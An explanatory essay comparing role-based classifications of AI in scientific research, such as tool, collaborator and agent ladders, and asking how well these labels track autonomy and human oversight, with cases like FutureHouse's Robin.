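# AI as Tool, Collaborator or Agent: Role-Based Classifications of AI in Research and Their Limits for Tracking Autonomy

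## What does it mean to classify AI in research by its role?

People who do research with artificial intelligence (AI) often sum up its part in the work with a role label, a word or phrase such as "tool", "assistant", "collaborator", "agent" or "scientist". A role-based classification is a set of these labels, usually ordered from least to most independent, used to sort systems or projects. Surveys of AI in science contain many such classifications. AI companies use similar terms to describe how much of AI development they have handed to AI, and some policy papers now attach consequences to these terms.

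The labels "tool", "collaborator" and "agent" are convenient shorthand. People disagree about whether a label indicates how much autonomy a system has, and therefore how closely someone should supervise it.

### One project, several descriptions

In May 2025 FutureHouse, which says its mission is to automate scientific discovery, announced that its system Robin had found a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin coordinates three AI agents: Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates candidate drugs, and Finch analyses data.

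*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the work. After Crow reviewed the literature, Robin hypothesised that patients might benefit if a layer of cells at the back of the eye became better at phagocytosis, the engulfing of debris. Falcon evaluated candidate molecules, people tested ten in the laboratory, and Finch found in the data that one, Y-27632, improved phagocytosis. Robin then proposed an RNA-sequencing experiment to find out why. People ran it, and Finch picked out a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin also proposed a second batch of drugs, and the best performer was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

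FutureHouse could have reported all this as "we used an AI tool". Readers would then assume that the scientists had the ideas, checked the software's output before relying on it, and would answer for any mistakes. If it had instead written "an AI agent did the research", readers would assume that the system chose its own problem while people watched, and perhaps that it could do the same again with nobody present.

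Rodriques and colleagues' preprint, *Robin* (2025), credits the system with every hypothesis, experiment choice and data analysis, which is far more than "tool" suggests. But Robin still depended on people. The preprint describes it as "tasked" with the disease and acknowledges that Finch, which analyzed the data, relied heavily on prompts from domain experts to produce dependable analyses. People also did all the physical work.

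The labels Robin actually received are no more uniform. When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, its press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), described Robin as a "research assistant" made up of "autonomous" agents and designed to "collaborate" with researchers. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), uses the term "semi-autonomous" instead.

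In a similar case from mathematics, a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, in July 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's headline, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, credits AI, but the article describes the mathematician Levent Alpöge using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement also credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

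### The research cycle

Laying out the research cycle makes it easier to see what a role label summarises. The cycle consists of choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running experiments, analysing the results and reporting them. The results usually suggest new hypotheses, and the cycle starts again. For Robin, the division of work looked roughly like this.

| Stage | Who did it |
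|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People, who assigned the disease |
| Forming hypotheses | Robin |
| Designing experiments | Robin |
| Running experiments | People, in the laboratory |
| Analysing results | Robin, with prompts from domain experts |
| Reporting | Robin made the main figures; FutureHouse does not credit it with the text |

Two kinds of work occur across these stages. Direction-setting is deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run, and execution is carrying out those decisions. In the Robin project, people and the machine shared both kinds of work. People set the overall question and did the laboratory work, while Robin chose the experiments and did the analysis.

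The table also omits a limit on what Robin could do. Robin could not handle a cell culture itself, so people could have declined to run any experiment it proposed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this a mediated environment, meaning one in which an AI system affects the physical world only through human intermediaries. The limit came from how the laboratory was arranged rather than from anything in the software.

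### Autonomy, capability and oversight

Autonomy is how far a system acts and decides without human direction or approval. Capability is how well it performs a task, regardless of how much freedom people give it. Either can be high while the other is low, but the two are easy to confuse because people tend to give more freedom to systems that perform well.

In *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, Koichi Takahashi uses extreme examples to distinguish autonomy from capability. He places AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, near the bottom of his autonomy scale because people gave it both the space of moves to search and the measure of a good result. He places an imaginary artificial cell near the top. The cell has a simple genetic circuit and, to survive, builds a crude representation of its surroundings by trial and error. It would be bad at almost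 everything, but nobody would set its goals. In a more ordinary case, a mediocre model that a scientist leaves to choose and run simulations all weekend would have more autonomy than an excellent model that may only answer the scientist's questions.

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to know what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or change it. It includes review, in which a person or another AI system checks work or conduct for error or harm, and authorization, the approval of a consequential step such as a large training run or a release. Having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee any of this. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026) frames the difficulty as whether people can stay meaningfully engaged with opaque systems rather than merely present. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues,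 2025) gives an example from AutoGen, a software framework for building AI agents. A developer can set up one agent that talks to the user while numerous sub-agents work behind it without consulting anyone, so a human is in the loop but has no part in most of the activity.

Researchers disagree about whether more autonomy has to mean less oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a system can become more autonomous only if external direction or oversight becomes less frequent or weaker. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants both to be high. Under the definitions used here, each view is partly right. A system that needs fewer approvals is by definition more autonomous, so more autonomy does mean less authorization. But people may still be able to see what the system is doing and halt it, and those abilities depend on logs, interfaces and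 attention as much as on how often the system needs approval.

### What a classification is for

People classify AI for different reasons, and a scheme that suits one purpose may not suit another. Some want to describe a field. Takahashi, for example, mainly wanted a roadmap of how the automation of science might develop and a way to discuss its effects on society. Others want to compare systems. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists the system's "autonomy level" as semi-autonomous with checkpoints, alongside its domain and availability.

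A classification may also be meant to help people decide how closely to supervise an AI system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want levels of autonomy because an agent that executes a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need rigorous verification and monitoring. Cihon and colleagues list similar uses, including assessing risk, choosing safeguards and fallback options before deployment, and working out whether the developer or the user is accountable when something goes wrong.

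The dispute over role labels is about supervision. Labelling a borderline system an "assistant" when "agent" would be better makes a survey slightly worse, but if a laboratory drops a check because of the same mistake, it may miss an error that the check would have caught. The opposite mistake needlessly puts a harmless system through procedures meant for a dangerous one. Someone can therefore think a set of labels works well for organising a literature review and still object to a safety rule that depends on it.

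### Where the scales came from

Researchers were ranking machines by independence before modern AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person makes every decision and the computer at most carries it out. Further up, the computer offers options, and then recommends one. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it informs the person in time to stop the action. From level 7 the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person finds out about it. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the person.

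Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, and Sheridan answered that such guidance "was never intended". The problem of using a descriptive scale to make practical decisions therefore dates back to the first of these scales.

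The best-known descendant is J3016, the driving-automation standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The levels are based on the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, both in moment-to-moment driving and in the fallback when the system cannot continue. Features that intervene only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, do not affect the level because they do not change the driver's role.

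ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, calls J3016 descriptive and informative rather than normative, but notes that it may help people who draft laws and policies. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, both the US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted the classification.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in general, and Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, adapted them to experimental science in an October 2024 preprint. Takahashi's scale has seven levels, which differ in how much people still have to contribute.

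| Level | People supply | The machine does | Takahashi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program | Calculates | Ballistics on ENIAC, an early computer |
| 1 | Search space; measure of a good answer | Searches a closed problem, entirely inside the computer | AlphaGo |
| 2 | Search range; measure of a good answer | Searches by running real experiments | Robotic search for photocatalysts at Liverpool |
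| 3 | Form of the hypotheses; way of building a first model; measure of information gained | Generates hypotheses in that form and plans tests of them | A robot system that improves models of yeast |
| 4 | Subject of research; measure of information gained | Generates hypotheses in any form | Sakana AI's automated machine-learning research, within that narrow field |
| 5 | Aim of the research | Plans the research and devises its own measure of information gained | None |
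| 6 | Nothing | Sets its own aims and pursues them | None |

Takahashi concedes that the number and order of the middle levels are partly arbitrary. The scale also leaves out how hard the scientific problem is, whereas SAE's levels account for where a car can drive itself. A system might therefore reach level 4 on trivial problems while AI for harder problems has only reached level 2.

That seems reasonable for a roadmap, but there is a larger gap when the levels are used to track supervision. Takahashi's middle levels record what people put in, but not whether anyone approves the experiments along the way. Two laboratories could run the same system, one with a scientist approving each experiment and the other with no approval, and both would be at level 4.

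### What a label would have to do

A role label can track autonomy only if its criteria are observable, different raters apply it in the same way, and it changes when control changes.

Observable criteria are things a rater can look up, such as a setting, a log or a record of approvals. For example, AutoGen has a setting for whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Cihon and colleagues could read this setting from the source code. It is harder to say what a rater would look up to decide whether Robin is a "collaborator".

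Cihon and colleagues report how closely three researchers on the same project agreed when scoring ten AutoGen applications on five attributes. They used Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for how the application kept humans in the loop, but only 0.30 for which actions the application could take, partly because developers can add their own tools that the framework does not reveal. The raters had written criteria and the code, so raters with only a published paper and a word like "assistant" to go on would presumably agree less.

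J3016 captures only some of the changes in control that an overseer would want to track. The level depends on which features are engaged, so it changes when the driver switches features. But the standard defines roles by what the design expects, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver, and the level stays the same. This helps establish who was responsible for watching, but is less useful for finding out whether anyone is actually watching. The same problem can arise in research, where a scientist who has approved a year of sensible proposals from an AI system may well stop reading them closely.

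Developers can also change how much control a system has without changing its scientific work. Suppose FutureHouse connected Robin to a robotic laboratory and let it run experiments without asking permission. Its hypotheses and analyses might be the same as before, but a label that tracked autonomy would have to change.

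## How do the main classifications of AI in research define their categories?

Six classifications of AI in research published between 2024 and 2026 have overlapping labels but different criteria for assigning them. Three include a "scientist" and four include a "collaborator". In two of the classifications, a system gets a higher label mainly by producing better ideas, in two others mainly by handling more of the research cycle, and in the remaining two by working with less instruction. If FutureHouse let Robin run experiments without asking permission, some classifications would therefore give it a new label and others would not.

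### Labels that depend on the quality of ideas

*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an early classification from biomedicine, describes what it would take to build an "AI scientist" and defines four levels of autonomy. The levels are meant to be specific to biology because existing taxonomies of AI agents considered only how people and machines divide responsibility and did not address discovery.

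At level 0 there is no agent. Scientists use a machine-learning model's predictions and do the thinking themselves. For example, one group ran AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how proteins fit together, on a little-understood protein called DONSON and then formed a hypothesis about its function. At level 1, scientists set the hypothesis and list the tasks, and an "assistant" carries them out. The examples are ChemCrow, which finds and summarises chemistry literature to inform experiments, and AutoBA, which automates the analysis of several kinds of molecular data. A level 2 "collaborator" helps refine a hypothesis that a scientist proposed and works out which tasks would test it. A level 3 "scientist" forms the hypothesis with people, and its ideas must go beyond what a reader could infer from the literature alone.

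In genetics, a level 1 agent could write the code for a genome-wide association study, a search for genetic variants linked to a trait. It would filter the data, fill in gaps and run the appropriate statistical tests. A level 2 agent might start from a scientist's hypothesis that a drug helps only some people with an inherited form of epilepsy, combine earlier genetic studies to predict whom it helps, and check the prediction in the laboratory. A level 3 agent would help set up new studies and invent statistical methods for analysing them.

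Gao and colleagues give an agent separate levels for hypotheses, experiments and reasoning, and its overall level is the lowest of the three. In 2024 they judged that nobody had built an agent at level 2 or 3.

Human duties barely change between levels 2 and 3, the top two levels. At both, the agent chooses and completes the tasks, and the only difference is that a human scientist proposes the initial hypothesis at level 2. A level 3 "scientist" differs from a level 2 "collaborator" mainly in having more original ideas and more inventive methods. Gao and colleagues call these levels of autonomy, but under the definitions used here originality is a matter of capability, so an agent could reach level 3 by becoming more capable, with hardly any more freedom.

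Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, relies on a similar judgment but applies it at a single threshold. Qi, a physicist at Stanford, describes a gradual path in which researchers first give AI access to their software, databases and instruments, then hand over repetitive work such as literature reviews, parameter sweeps and data cleaning. AI passes from tool to collaborator when its contribution to a project is comparable to a graduate student's. Until then it speeds up tasks that people have formulated, and afterwards it begins to influence the direction of the research. Qi compares this threshold to the Turing test, except that the AI would have to contribute to publishable work at the level of a recognised human contributor instead of passing for a person in conversation.

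Qi names no system that has passed and expects the threshold to differ between disciplines. The essay is mostly about how AI could spread practical know-how that scientists now learn through apprenticeship. The threshold marks a point where science itself would start to work differently.

The threshold is hard to use for sorting systems because graduate students' contributions vary widely. A first-year student cleaning data does not contribute what a student finishing a thesis does. The threshold also does not account for how a contribution came about. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was worth more than most students' papers, whether Claude Fable 5 found it in reply to one question or after days of unsupervised searching.

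### Labels that depend on how much of the research AI handles

In *From Automation to Autonomy*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed scientific uses of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that earlier surveys often covered only particular disciplines or described what LLMs could do at one moment, and so may have missed a trend towards greater autonomy. To chart this trend, they divided the scientific method into six stages, from defining a problem to refining the work after getting results, and sorted systems into three levels of autonomy.

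A "tool" performs a well-defined task within one stage, under direct supervision. PaperQA, which retrieves scientific papers to answer questions, is an example. An "analyst" can complete a sequence of tasks with less human involvement between steps, but people set the goal, supply the data and judge the findings. The analysts include Coscientist, which designs and carries out chemistry experiments, and AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses for a goal set by a scientist. Zheng and colleagues also put FutureHouse's multi-agent work at this level.

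A "scientist" moves through several stages with minimal human intervention. The AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory and Zochi all go from reviewing literature to producing research, often as a draft paper. They work within AI research, where an experiment is usually a program that the system can run itself. Even these systems tend to stay within one topic. For Zheng and colleagues, a system that identifies the implications of its findings and chooses what to investigate next is a goal for the future.

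Because this scheme ties tools to a single stage, a system that generates hypotheses can still count as a tool. Zheng and colleagues class several hypothesis generators this way, including MOOSE-Chem, which proposes hypotheses in chemistry. Under a scheme like Qi's, the same system could count as a collaborator if it produced a good enough hypothesis.

The line between analyst and scientist is harder to apply. According to Zheng and colleagues, scientists differ from analysts in how they develop ideas and how they refine their work after seeing results, but the systems they class as scientists also differ widely from one another on both. Agent Laboratory begins with a research objective that a person has defined, while the second version of The AI Scientist can begin with an abstract theme. The term "minimal intervention" has to cover both The AI Scientist, which relies on AI reviewers to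 criticise its work, and Zochi, which takes high-level feedback from human experts that can send it back to forming a new hypothesis.

Gao and colleagues placed no systems at the "scientist" level in 2024, but a year later Zheng and colleagues placed several there. This is partly because new systems had appeared and partly because the two groups defined the level differently. Gao and colleagues required ideas that go beyond the literature, while Zheng and colleagues required a system to carry out most of the research cycle.

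Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Large Language Models in Scientific Innovation*, also ranked the roles at first, in a pyramid with "evaluator" at the bottom, then "collaborator", then "scientist". The evaluator summarised the literature and judged its quality. In a 2026 revision, they put a new role, "assistant", at the bottom and moved the evaluator out of the ranking, as a role that checks what the other three produce. This makes sense because reviewing is a kind of work that a system can do with a lot of independence or very little.

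The revised roles differ in autonomy, cognitive function and innovation. Zhang and colleagues base cognitive function on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. Innovation refers to what the output adds to science.

- Assistants find, understand and apply existing knowledge, for example by extracting the names of genes and diseases from millions of abstracts. Their output supports other people's research.
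- Collaborators analyse, evaluate and create. They propose hypotheses, as MOOSE-Chem and related systems do, or help with experiments. What they offer are candidate contributions, which people still have to validate.
- Scientists attempt larger parts of the research with limited step-by-step intervention. They may aim to complete the research process efficiently or to find something new to humanity.

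Collaborators already reach the top of Bloom's scale when they help with experiments, so the distinction between them and scientists depends largely on autonomy. But autonomy does not separate the two roles very cleanly, since the "scientist" role covers both fully automatic pipelines and systems that let experts intervene at set checkpoints. It also covers AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates programs, scores them with an external test and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve would probably rank near the bottom of Takahashi's scale, with AlphaGo, because people supply the measure of a good answer.

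Zhang and colleagues do not think autonomy alone can define a role, because each role also fails in its own ways and needs its own oversight. An assistant's output is limited and fairly easy to check, whereas a mistake by an AI acting as a scientist may lie anywhere in a long series of steps. They want people to match models, tools and supervision to particular scientific functions. For the same reason, they apply a label to a system set up for a particular task rather than to the underlying model, so the same model could be an assistant in one task and a scientist in another.

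### Labels that depend on who takes the next step

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) is a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers. It defines five levels according to the software a researcher might use. Level 0, "classical", involves no AI. A level 1 "consultant" is a chatbot that answers questions. A level 2 "typist", such as GitHub Copilot, writes code or text but never runs it. A level 3 "collaborator" is a coding agent, such as Claude Code, that can edit files, run programs and correct its own work. If a researcher asks for an optimisation algorithm, the agent writes it, runs it and rechecks its work if the results seem odd. It then stops, and the researcher reviews the output and assigns the next task.

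The researcher gives a level 4 "research associate" a question, the tools and data, and any earlier work, and the agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent runs experiments, records the results and updates the plan by itself for hours or days. It follows written rules of good practice, such as changing only one variable per experiment. Zimmer and colleagues' longest session ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention. They warn that an agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction, and that the researcher still has to verify the results and check whether they are new.

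"Research associate" sounds humbler than "scientist", which fits Zimmer and colleagues' view that the researcher should remain the principal investigator and set the direction. The 20-hour session shows that the humbler name does not mean closer supervision. Zimmer and colleagues also say that the levels can overlap and that a researcher may use several in one project. They aim to help people choose a suitable level for each task, so they do not need to assign a whole project to one level.

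The use of "collaborator" in *The Agentic Researcher* conflicts with two of the other schemes. Its collaborator never sets the research direction, whereas Qi calls an AI a collaborator once it starts to influence that direction. Gao and colleagues would call an agent an assistant if it only completed tasks a scientist had chosen.

Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Prompts to Context*, also rank AI by how much initiative it takes, but for record-keeping. They built an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can search, to describe the tasks, participants, resources and constraints in work with generative AI. Records made with it should let a team trace how it reached a result and who was responsible. The AI's level depends on how closely people specify the task, how much initiative the AI takes in carrying it out, and how far it shapes decisions during the work.

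A "tool" does limited jobs under tight instructions, such as completing code or correcting grammar. A "partner" suggests alternatives and points out trade-offs, like a research assistant that analyses data and proposes directions for further inquiry. An "autonomous agent" receives a high-level goal and plans and coordinates the steps itself. Lê and colleagues tried the ontology on a software team building a feature for viewing and updating learners' competency profiles, so the case offers little evidence about how the levels would work in a laboratory. The ontology can record the AI's role in each task, so a team could look up, for example, that the AI was a tool when they designed the feature and a partner when they tested it.

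### The six schemes side by side

| Scheme | Label | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0: No AI agent | Makes predictions in predefined tasks | Set the hypothesis and tasks; carry out the tasks |
| | 1: Assistant | Completes narrow tasks; combines existing knowledge | Set the hypothesis and tasks |
| | 2: Collaborator | Chooses and completes tasks; extends known trends | Propose the first hypothesis and refine it with the agent |
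| | 3: Scientist | Chooses and completes tasks; has ideas that go beyond the literature | Form the hypothesis with the agent |
| Qi | Tool | Helps with tasks that people formulated | Formulate the tasks |
| | Collaborator | Contributes as much as a graduate student | Share influence over the direction |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1: Tool | Performs a defined task in one stage | Allocate tasks; check the output |
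| | 2: Analyst | Completes a sequence of tasks towards a set goal | Define the problem; validate the output |
| | 3: Scientist | Works through several stages of open-ended research | Intervene minimally |
| Zhang and colleagues | Assistant | Finds, understands and applies existing knowledge | Verify and interpret |
| | Collaborator | Proposes hypotheses; helps with experiments | Supervise and validate |
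| | Scientist | Carries out large parts of the research | Oversee, with limited step-by-step intervention |
| | Evaluator (unranked) | Judges other work against criteria | Supervise as experts |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 0: Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| | 1: Consultant | Answers questions | Ask; evaluate the answers |
| | 2: Typist | Writes code or text without running it | Think, review and decide |
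| | 3: Collaborator | Implements, runs and revises one task | Review each output; assign the next task |
| | 4: Research associate | Continues from one experiment to the next | Steer and audit |
| Lê and colleagues | Tool | Does bounded jobs under tight instructions | Control the objective and the limits |
| | Partner | Offers options that influence decisions | Frame the objective; make final decisions |
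| | Autonomous agent | Plans and carries out many steps | Set high-level goals; oversee and validate |

### Which criteria a rater could check

The criteria in *The Agentic Researcher* are the easiest to check. A system's logs will usually show whether it ran the code it wrote and started another experiment without waiting for a person. The division of duties in Gao and colleagues' scheme is nearly as easy to check, because prompts and laboratory notes should show who proposed the hypothesis and who chose the tasks. A rater could also count how many of Zheng and colleagues' six stages a system covers, if its developers described it in enough detail.

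Other criteria seem observable but require the rater to choose a threshold. A rater could count how often people intervened in a project, but Zheng and colleagues do not say how few interventions count as "minimal". Only some of the criteria that Lê and colleagues use are observable. A rater can tell from the prompts how closely people specified a task, and from a log which actions the AI started. But to judge how far the AI shaped the team's decisions, the rater has to guess what the team would have decided without it.

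The remaining criteria are judgments of intellectual contribution. They include the graduate-student test, the originality of a hypothesis, and Zhang and colleagues' dimensions of cognitive function and innovation. Only people who know the field can apply these criteria, and those people may later change their minds. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) describe a published correction to a widely cited result in automated materials discovery. The correction clarified that the "novel" compounds were new to a prediction platform rather than to science, and removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. If the system's label had depended on novelty, the correction would have lowered it, even though the system had worked as autonomously as previously believed.

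Observable criteria have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure the value of the work. An agent that runs pointless experiments all night could still meet the definition of a research associate. Assessing how much AI added to a discovery therefore requires an expert's judgment, but logs are a better way to find out how often a person could have stepped in.

### The case for ladders as description

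Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that recent surveys have largely replaced the division between automated and non-automated systems with graded levels. Their own report, a two-year community roadmap for autonomous science that Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in July 2026, uses the levels of tool, analyst and scientist. They value this scale because it lets people place a system at a particular level without claiming that it is autonomous in every respect.

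If "automated" and "not automated" were the only categories, a writer describing the field at that time would have had to ignore a good deal of progress or exaggerate it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an AI system had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment on its own. The systems that reasoned most independently left the laboratory work to people. Claims of novelty had been challenged for the systems that synthesised materials most independently, and the systems that completed the whole cycle without people did so only on computers.

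The ladder is also useful for planning. The roadmap groups its milestones into phases that progress from tool to analyst to scientist, so laboratories can see which improvements should come first. A plan with "autonomous science" as its only goal would give them much less guidance.

Ladders also let people compare systems that have little else in common. No single test would suit a program that searches papers, an agent that designs proteins and an agent that trains machine-learning models, but researchers can ask whether each one performs a single task or moves through several stages. Zheng and colleagues could therefore put DrugAgent, which automates parts of drug discovery, at the same level as DS-Agent, which does data science. They could do this from published papers, whereas a more exact scheme might need logs that developers have not released. The level names are also easy to learn,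 since most readers already have some idea of how an assistant differs from a scientist.

These are good reasons to use a ladder to describe a field, but weaker reasons to use one to assess a single system. The efforts that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe fall short in different places, and a single level would not show where. A level also doesn't show whether the results are sound. The roadmap addresses this by tracking, separately from the ladder, a "capability-reliability gap" between what systems can propose and what people can trust.

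Labels can also be compared only within one scheme. Gao and colleagues describe Coscientist as a research assistant, Zheng and colleagues list it as an analyst, and Zhang and colleagues cite it under both collaborator and scientist. A reader who sees only the labels cannot tell whether these authors disagree about what Coscientist did or what the words mean.

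## Does the label describe the AI's role or the human's?

Some of the confusion over words like "collaborator" arises because a role label can describe either what the AI does for the person or what the person does for the AI. Two widely used general schemes for ranking AI systems both include a "consultant" and a "collaborator", but they differ on whose role the labels describe.

### Naming the AI's role

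*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind framework for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The framework ranks systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by the range of tasks they can handle. A separate scale for autonomy names each level after the AI's role in the work.

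| Level | AI's role | How people and AI divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Using a search engine |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does something substantial, but only when a person calls on it | Having a language model summarise documents |
| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program |
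| 4 | Expert | The AI leads; the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Advancing science with AI, as in protein folding |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants, which did not yet exist |

Morris and colleagues add that a level 5 agent would know when to consult people, even though it would not need continuous oversight.

### Naming the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They therefore name their levels after the user's role.

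| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand | Plan the work; decide when the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the agent's work; take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback; request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
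| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs permission | Approve or refuse; supply passwords | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Read activity logs; shut the agent off | The AI Scientist |

The word "consultant" describes nearly opposite situations in these schemes. On the DeepMind scale from Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant, and it waits for the person running the project to ask it something. Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whose advice the agent seeks while leading the project. The level numbers differ too. "Consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" level 3 on the DeepMind scale, while Feng and colleagues reverse them.

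Shortening a label can hide whose role it describes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a tool that organisations can use to assess the risk of their own agents. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels but shortens "user as a consultant" to "L3: Consultant". The paper explains the level correctly, but assessors choose the level themselves, and one who relied on the name could choose L3 for a chatbot that only answers questions, which belongs at level 1. That mistake would move a system on the border between low and medium risk into the medium tier. Choosing "L2: Collaborator" for an agent that leads the work and only asks for advice could leave a borderline system in the low tier.

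### One literature review on both scales

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT. The model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes. The example at each level can also be placed on Morris and colleagues' scale.

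At level 1, the user decides to read reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked and completes lines of code. The user is an operator. The AI is arguably a tool when it completes a line of code and a consultant when it summarises reports, since Morris and colleagues give summarising documents as their example of consulting.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user delegates the reading to the agent but keeps control of the hypotheses and the data analysis. If the agent reports a paywall, the user decides whether the article is worth getting. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over. Both are collaborators, although it is debatable whether they are equals when the user controls the hypotheses.

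At level 3, the agent plans the whole review. It asks the user which areas to explore further and whether its references are reliable. If the user thinks it is too early for quantitative analysis, the agent removes that step. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but cannot edit its work directly. The user is now a consultant and the AI is an expert, because the AI leads and the user gives guidance.

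At level 4, the agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It chooses the datasets, skips most articles it cannot open, and interrupts the user only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. The user is an approver who still contributes something, though entering a password barely counts as guidance. The AI falls somewhere between expert and agent.

At level 5, the agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. Feng and colleagues call the user an observer at this level, and Morris and colleagues, in the DeepMind scale, call the AI an agent. The two scales do not quite match, because Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent gives the user no way to contribute. An agent that stopped once to ask the user a good question could still be at the top of the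 DeepMind scale, but would have to move down on Feng and colleagues' scale.

### What a rater needs to know

To name the AI's role, a rater has to judge how much the AI contributed. An AI is a tool if its work was mundane and a consultant if the work was substantial, while a collaborator has to be something like an equal. The same summary of ten papers might be a minor convenience to a specialist who has read them and the main source of ideas for a newcomer.

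Protein folding is harder to classify. Gao and colleagues put scientists' use of AlphaFold-Multimer at level 0 of their biomedical scheme because the scientists do the thinking. Morris and colleagues use protein folding as an example of level 4, where AI acts as an expert. But a person who gives AlphaFold a protein sequence and receives a predicted structure is still leading the interaction in any ordinary sense. The higher label makes more sense as a judgment of how valuable the prediction is.

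To name the user's role, a rater has to find out whether the user can edit the agent's work or only request changes, and whether the agent waits for approval or the user can only watch and switch it off. The rater can often learn this from the interface and documentation.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the user-centred levels to 30 widely used products, using public information and correspondence with developers but no experiments on how the agents behaved. One product could cover several levels. Ordinary chat was level 1, while "deep research" in the same product was anywhere from level 3 to level 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing them, but at level 5 once they ran automatically in response to events. A rater therefore has to know which mode someone used as well as the product's name.

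Deep research agents also give users widely different roles, from contributing expertise when the agent asks for it to only watching. Public documents don't always make clear which controls a user has.

A rater also needs to know who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and the user can be another AI system. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The "approver" in a system with several agents may therefore be software.

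### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues use the literature-review example to argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The agent is equally capable in all five versions, so the differences in autonomy must come from how its developers set it up.

Morris and colleagues accept much of this. They think that greater capability "unlocks" new ways of working with AI but does not determine which one people choose, and that a lower level of autonomy may be preferable even when a higher one is possible. But they link each level to the performance it would probably need. AI as an expert, for example, would probably require a general system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. This is a prediction about when people could successfully use AI in that role, but a developer could give a much worse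 system the same freedom, and an overseer would have good reason to worry about it.

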